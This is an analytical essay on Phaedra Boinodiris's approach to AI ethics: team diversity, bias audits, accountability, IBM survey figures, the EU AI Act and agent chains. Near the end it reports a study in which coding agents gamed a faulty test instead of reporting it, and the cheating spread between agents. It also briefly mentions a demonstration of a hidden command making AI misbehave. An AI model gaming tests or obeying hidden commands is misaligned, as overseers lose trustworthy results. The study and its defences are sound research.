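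### From problem solvers to people's backgrounds

Hong and Page's theorem covers only "functional" diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and look for solutions. Hong and Page think that race, gender, age and experience may influence these differences, but they also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust. Boinodiris discusses diversity of profession and of what she calls "lived world experiences" without clearly distinguishing them. A linguist and a lawyer almost certainly approach a problem differently, but two engineers of different races who took the same courses may not.

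A team that reviews an AI model also has a different task from the groups in the theorems, because it usually has to decide whether to approve the model and cannot average a yes and a no. *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* notes that researchers had not systematically studied the trade-off between diversity and expertise in small groups that discuss yes-or-no questions. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) reports that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity.

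The most relevant test is a field experiment by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), reported in *Biased Programmers?* About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, each wrote a program to predict people's math scores from biographical details on a job application. Cowgill and colleagues ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew, producing 8.2 million predictions. They also changed a candidate's gender, and nothing else, to see whether the prediction changed.

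They divided the engineers at random into four groups. One received unrepresentative training data, and another received representative data. The other two received the unrepresentative data and a reminder about bias, and one of these also received a short, plain-language guide to correcting the flaw.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. A third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate overall but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

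Research on diversity gives mixed support to Boinodiris's case. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. But engineers of the same gender, especially men, tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's was more accurate than averaging two men's, an example of the diversity prediction theorem. To get the same benefit, a company would have to build separate models and combine them. Adding a woman to a team that builds a single model may not have that effect.

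Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment reveals little about those groups. The engineers worked alone, so it did not test whether a mixed team notices problems in discussion, and they did not use large language models. *Empower Diversity in AI Development* (2024) argues that diverse teams reduce blind spots but offers no new test of this. For now, the evidence that spending on representative data reduces bias is stronger than the evidence that changing the team does. Boinodiris would probably welcome the emphasis on data, since she says choosing and preparing it takes well over 70% of the work of creating a model. In the IBM article, she advises employers to hire people who can gather representative data with consent and who will work closely with experts in the subject.

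### Bias audits

Boinodiris recommends checking a model before and after deployment, and in the IBM article she adds that the best time to identify risks is before anyone builds it. She does not specify there what an audit should measure. A common measure for hiring is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. US employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

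The ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Suppose a model's bias lowers one group's selection rate by three percentage points, the upper end of what An, Huang and colleagues estimated. If the other group's rate is 50%, the ratio is 47/50, or 0.94, and the tool passes. If that rate is 10%, the ratio is 7/10, or 0.7, and it fails. An employer that interviews few applicants therefore has more reason to worry about a small bias in scores.

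A low ratio may also reflect real differences between the applicants. To isolate the model's part, an auditor can change only the candidate's gender, as Cowgill and colleagues did. The test has to resemble real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions against bias, which earlier studies had suggested were enough, failed once the prompt included details such as the company's culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black and female candidates.

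The contrast with An, Huang and colleagues' results for Black men is a reason to audit each use separately, whatever a vendor's general test shows. Audits are also needed after deployment because a vendor may replace the underlying model and the mix of applicants may change.

### Risk forms and IBM's Center of Excellence

Many organizations ask the person responsible for a model to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a form that helps governance staff find risks before deployment. According to GovTech, typical questions cover the model's purpose, its risk of disparate impact, and how that person is assessing its fairness and making it explainable.

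Boinodiris thinks these forms often fail because most owners do not know how to judge the risks. She gives the example of an owner who asks how a model could be unfair if it collects no personally identifiable information. Other details can stand in for the missing ones. A postal code may indicate race, and a gap in employment may indicate that someone took time off to raise children. A model that uses these details can put racial groups or these parents at a disadvantage, even if its data contains no names.

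She wants groups of people with widely varying experience to discuss the risks instead of leaving them to one owner with a checklist. Members need to feel safe raising objections, because a junior employee who fears the consequences may keep quiet about a problem that nobody else has seen. Hong and Page's warning about conflict and mistrust in diverse groups is another reason members need to feel safe.

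Her example is IBM's Trustworthy AI Center of Excellence, which she co-leads, according to IBM's *The Power of Representation*. The center is open to any employee interested in AI or its ethics and offers classes and self-guided courses. Participants also work on real projects in multidisciplinary teams, looking for unintended effects and paying particular attention to people a model might marginalize. IBM has published reports on some of these projects and donated many of the design methods to Design Ethically, an open-source community.

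Practical work of this kind may be more effective than written guidance, since few of the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' study followed the guide they were given. But Boinodiris gives no figures in the IBM article on whether the center's groups find more risks than individual owners do. A company could test this cheaply by having an owner and a group assess the same model separately, then comparing both forms with the results of a later audit.

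## Trust, accountability and the governance she recommends

A group may notice more risks than one person, but Boinodiris also wants a named individual to be accountable for the AI an organization uses. She argued on the Pondering AI podcast in April 2025 that people must discuss accountability before they can discuss trust. Air Canada lacked that accountability when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer, even though an employee had admitted the answer was misleading.

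According to the synopsis of her Techstrong AI interview, Boinodiris thinks organizations often fail to identify who is responsible for what their AI does. Many also don't realize they use AI, because it came inside other business software.

In *Agentic AI and what we should understand*, an undated IBM Q&A, she told Finn that AI projects fail partly because people either do not trust the AI or trust it too much. Suppose a tool drafts replies to customers and 95% of them are correct. Employees who distrust the tool and rewrite every reply save no time, while those who send every reply unread send customers a wrong one about one time in 20. The company benefits most if employees know where the tool tends to fail and check those replies. A company that measures only how much its staff trust a model could therefore mistake carelessness for success.

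### The accountable executive's job

Boinodiris says the person accountable for AI needs funding and a lot of power. Otherwise, that person cannot pay for audits or stop a launch. The first task is to get everyone to agree that the organization's models must reflect its values. The next is to build an inventory of every model the organization has bought or is building, with basic information about each. Building the inventory is also how a company finds the AI hidden in its other software.

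The executive then has to keep track of current and upcoming laws. *The AI ethics trust engine*, from the IBM Institute for Business Value, mentions a Berlin bank that paid a €300,000 fine after it used AI to refuse a credit application without the transparency that EU data protection law requires.

Boinodiris considers legal compliance insufficient because a use of AI can be "lawful but awful". The October 2024 guide she co-wrote for the IBM Institute for Business Value takes this phrase from news coverage of the George Floyd case. A senior leader at a financial firm told IBM's researchers about a similar problem, which he called crossing the "creepy line", when something is legal and profitable but still feels wrong. His team checked whether each of the 165 features of a model used in pricing loans could plausibly affect a person's ability to repay, and removed three that had no causal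 link.

The executive must also be a good teacher. Staff who govern models need to learn to audit them, and staff who buy models need to learn to judge whether a vendor's product meets the organization's standards. Boinodiris also recommends a channel for user complaints and protection for employees who fear losing their jobs if they raise a concern.

In IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 76% of surveyed organizations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. But the title does not guarantee a budget or authority. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), two-thirds of 2,000 technology leaders said they were accountable for systems they did not fully control, and 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. Those conditions make it hard to keep an inventory, and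 only 37% of executives in the trust engine survey said their organization had one.

### Three trust factors and IBM's survey figures

The October 2024 guide organizes this advice around three "trust factors":

- **Accountability** concerns who is in charge of AI governance. Boinodiris and her coauthors recommend a senior executive with a funded mandate.
- **Transparency** concerns where the data came from and what the organization discloses about it. They recommend a multidisciplinary team that can also explain how often the organization audits a model and how much better it performs than a person.
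- **Explainability** concerns why a model gave a particular output. They want people to stay involved in decisions, and employers to reward staff who speak up when an output is confusing.

Only 21% of executives in the guide's research described their organization's governance as "systemic or innovative", the most mature levels. Yet 60% said they had placed clearly defined champions for generative AI throughout the organization. Assigning roles seems easier than building procedures that work. In the later trust engine survey, 53% of executives said their governing bodies for AI ethics were not effective.

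The guide also reports that AI ethics rose from 2.9% of AI spending in 2022 to 4.6% in 2024, but the trust engine report puts the 2024 figure at 7%. The guide came out before 2024 ended, so its figure was probably an estimate, but the difference is large enough to make the trend uncertain. The category is also broad, since the later survey counted training, tools, personnel, consulting and research.

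### The workshop and the client that wanted kindness

To turn values into something a developer can build, Boinodiris runs workshops in which mixed teams examine a use of AI that matters to the client. One client was a large police department, whose experts in policing and social work had not realized how much their knowledge mattered to decisions about AI. The teams work through four steps:

1. They ask whether the proposed use serves the organization's strategy or mission.
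2. They list its main intended effect, its other benefits and the harm it could do unintentionally.
3. In light of that harm, they choose the principles the AI should reflect.
4. They translate each principle into requirements for the model ("functional" requirements) and for the systems around it ("nonfunctional" requirements).

Her main example is a California company that wanted to use AI to assess students more fairly. Standard tests disadvantage some students, including those who are neurodivergent, come from another culture or speak English as a second language. The company's think tank chose "student-centric values", including kindness. The participants then had to decide what a software architect should build to make a model kind, and asked people from the affected communities what they would want.

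Boinodiris does not say what they decided, but the last steps might go as follows. One unintended effect could be that a student gives up after a series of blunt corrections. The model might therefore be required to explain each mistake without comparing the student with others. The surrounding system might be required to show a teacher the result first and let the student ask for a second assessment. An auditor can check whether a product meets these requirements much more easily than whether it shows "kindness".

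The method does not settle conflicts between principles. A model that softens bad news may spare a student's feelings but hide that the student needs help with reading. Someone has to choose which principle comes first, and this is another reason to have an accountable executive.

The example is also weak evidence that the workshops change anything. The podcast's host, Kimberly Nevala, had asked for a case of a client meaningfully changing a product or service. Boinodiris answered that this happens in every engagement, but her account of the school-assessment client does not describe any change to the product.

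### Why she puts literacy first

In her December 2024 Q&A, Boinodiris called AI literacy the most important ethical issue for the coming year, with accountability a close second. She argued that the world cannot solve problems such as biased algorithms and poor data privacy while many people do not know they are using AI.

Her main remedy for too much trust is AI literacy. On Pondering AI, she worried that people without it will assume that a model's answers must be correct, or that some organization must be accountable for them. She wants engineering schools to teach AI together with schools of government and philosophy, and museums and libraries to teach the public.

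Her ranking makes sense as an account of what people need to know. An executive cannot govern a model without knowing what to ask, and a social worker who thinks AI is only for programmers will not raise objections. The ranking is less convincing as the order in which to do the work. A company can have a small trained team list its models and test its hiring software long before the whole workforce is literate in AI. Knowledge also does not guarantee action. Cowgill and colleagues found that most engineers did not follow a plain-language guide to correcting bias.

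Executives may be overestimating their employees' AI literacy. In IBM's 2026 survey, 86% of CEOs believed their employees had the skills to work with AI, but the CEOs said only 25% of the workforce used it regularly. Some of the other employees may have no use for it.

### Where the failure rates come from

When critics object that governance slows innovation, Boinodiris points to how many AI projects fail. On Pondering AI she said 85% do and gave three reasons: the investment was not directly tied to the organization's strategy, the organization lacked skills, and people did not trust the models. She later told Finn that 75% of AI investments fail because they either get stuck at the proof-of-concept stage or never bring the expected return. She attributed the second figure only to "many analysts" and named no source for the first.

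The 85% figure probably comes from the research firm Gartner (2018), which predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, in algorithms or in the teams managing them. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, later writers may have misread this as a failure rate. Gartner could hardly have measured one, since only 4% of the chief information officers it surveyed had implemented AI. Errors are also different from failure, since a project can make some mistakes and still be worth the money, or be accurate and fail because nobody needs it. Gartner's *80% of Executives Think Automation Can Be Applied to Any Business Decision* (2022) later reported a survey in which an average of 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production.

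The 75% may come from IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025), though Boinodiris does not cite it. The 2,000 CEOs in that survey said only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years. The other 75% could include projects too new to have paid off and projects that made less money than hoped, such as one that returned 15% when the company expected 20%.

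*The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI*, which Boinodiris wrote with IBM staff writer Parker, cites a much lower number: Gartner forecast that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner blamed poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value.

None of these figures shows that distrust causes projects to fail. The CEOs in IBM's 2025 survey said the top barriers to innovation were poor collaboration between departments, aversion to risk and disruption, and lack of expertise. Boinodiris herself has not always put trust first. At the KMWorld conference in Washington in November 2025, she said the main reason for a lack of return was that the AI did not solve a business problem, according to Enterprise AI World's *Understanding the Ethical Risks Associated with Different Types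 of AI*.

Her best support comes from the trust engine survey, in which 56% of organizations named explainability, ethics, bias or trust as a key barrier to adopting AI. But that figure combines four concerns, and it doesn't measure how many projects failed because of any of them.

Even with an accurate failure rate, Boinodiris could not answer the critics, because slow approvals may be keeping projects stuck at proof of concept. To defend governance, she needs evidence that projects do better with it than without it.

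### Does governance improve results?

The trust engine report, to which Boinodiris contributed but not as an author, offers some evidence of this kind from a survey of 915 executives. Organizations in the top quarter for the share of AI spending that went to ethics reported 34% higher operating profit from AI in 2023 than those in the bottom quarter. The difference is relative, so if AI raised profit by 6% in the bottom group, it raised profit by about 8% in the top group.

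The authors acknowledge that ethics spending explains only a "relatively modest" part of the benefit and that the link is probably related to organizations' experience with AI. Experienced companies may earn more from AI and also spend more on ethics, without the spending causing the earnings. Executives also had to estimate how much of their profit came from AI, and those who had paid for an ethics program had a motive to think it worked.

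The 2026 survey of technology leaders has the same weakness. Organizations that built controls into their systems deployed 16 times as many AI agents as those relying on manual governance, and their operating margins were 18% higher. The IBM Institute for Business Value cautions that such associations do not prove causation. Given IBM's commercial interest, independent research would be more persuasive.

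The critics have a point about delay, and the trust engine report concedes that controls can delay projects or limit what a company does with AI. At Fidelity Investments, one of the report's success stories, a senior vice president had to explain to colleagues why controls mattered, and the company reduced the resistance by streamlining its process. The report suggests quick checks for low-risk uses, such as drafting content, and close oversight for uses such as health care and financial decisions. A company could test this approach by introducing it in some departments first, then comparing how long projects take and how many errors reach customers.

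### Her hopes for Europe

Boinodiris wants outside auditors, as well as companies themselves, to check AI models. In December 2024 she hoped the EU would show the world how to certify auditors who could hold organizations accountable for "rogue models". She also hoped it would give subject experts more control over training data and lead the way on AI literacy.

The EU AI Act only partly meets these hopes. Under the act, approved outside bodies assess some high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, but the developers of most others, including hiring tools, can assess their own. Developers of high-risk systems must check the quality of their data, but the act does not give outside experts control over that data.

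Since February 2025 the act has also required organizations that provide or use AI to take steps to build AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening that duty and delaying the rules for high-risk systems, so companies should check which rules now apply to them.

### Agents and the loss of human checks

Boinodiris thinks all this matters more as companies adopt AI agents. She describes agentic AI as a series of models, each using the previous one's output as its input. If each of five models is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and none corrects another's mistakes, the chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten models, the figure falls to about 60%. A company therefore cannot judge a chain by testing each model separately.

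At the same time, fewer people are in a position to catch the errors. At KMWorld, Boinodiris warned that "with greater autonomy comes greater risk" and demonstrated how a hidden command can make AI misbehave. She and Parker describe a move from people approving each step to people only supervising. In their view, the accountable person is then whoever signs off on the use of the agents and of any software that governs them. They advise companies to start with their lowest-risk uses, limit what agents can do, require human approval for some actions and make sure someone can shut the system down.

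The scale of use makes these limits essential. The organizations in IBM's 2026 technology survey expect to run an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, which could together make hundreds of thousands of decisions a day. If a person spent one minute checking each of 300,000 decisions, the work would take 5,000 hours, or a full day for 625 employees. People can realistically check only the riskiest decisions, and software has to enforce the other limits, so her preference for people over software is hard to sustain at this scale.

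The same survey found that organizations had an average of 54 incidents involving agents in the previous year, about nine of which took more than four hours to resolve. The main effect was a data exposure or security breach in 37% of cases and a loss of trust among customers, partners or others in 13%.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after they saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

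Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. With the same warning posted, 20% of agents cheated when the system had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82% when it had already accepted it.

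These experiments support Boinodiris's concern about chained models. They also show that an agent's work can change how other agents behave even when it contains no error for them to copy, a problem her description leaves out. A company that audits each agent alone could miss this.

The results may not apply to every system. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks and ran most tests on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The choice of model may therefore matter as much as the oversight around it.

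Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Starting each task with a fresh agent may also help. When an agent saw a cheat accepted and then moved on to a new problem, it cheated 70% of the time. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheating.
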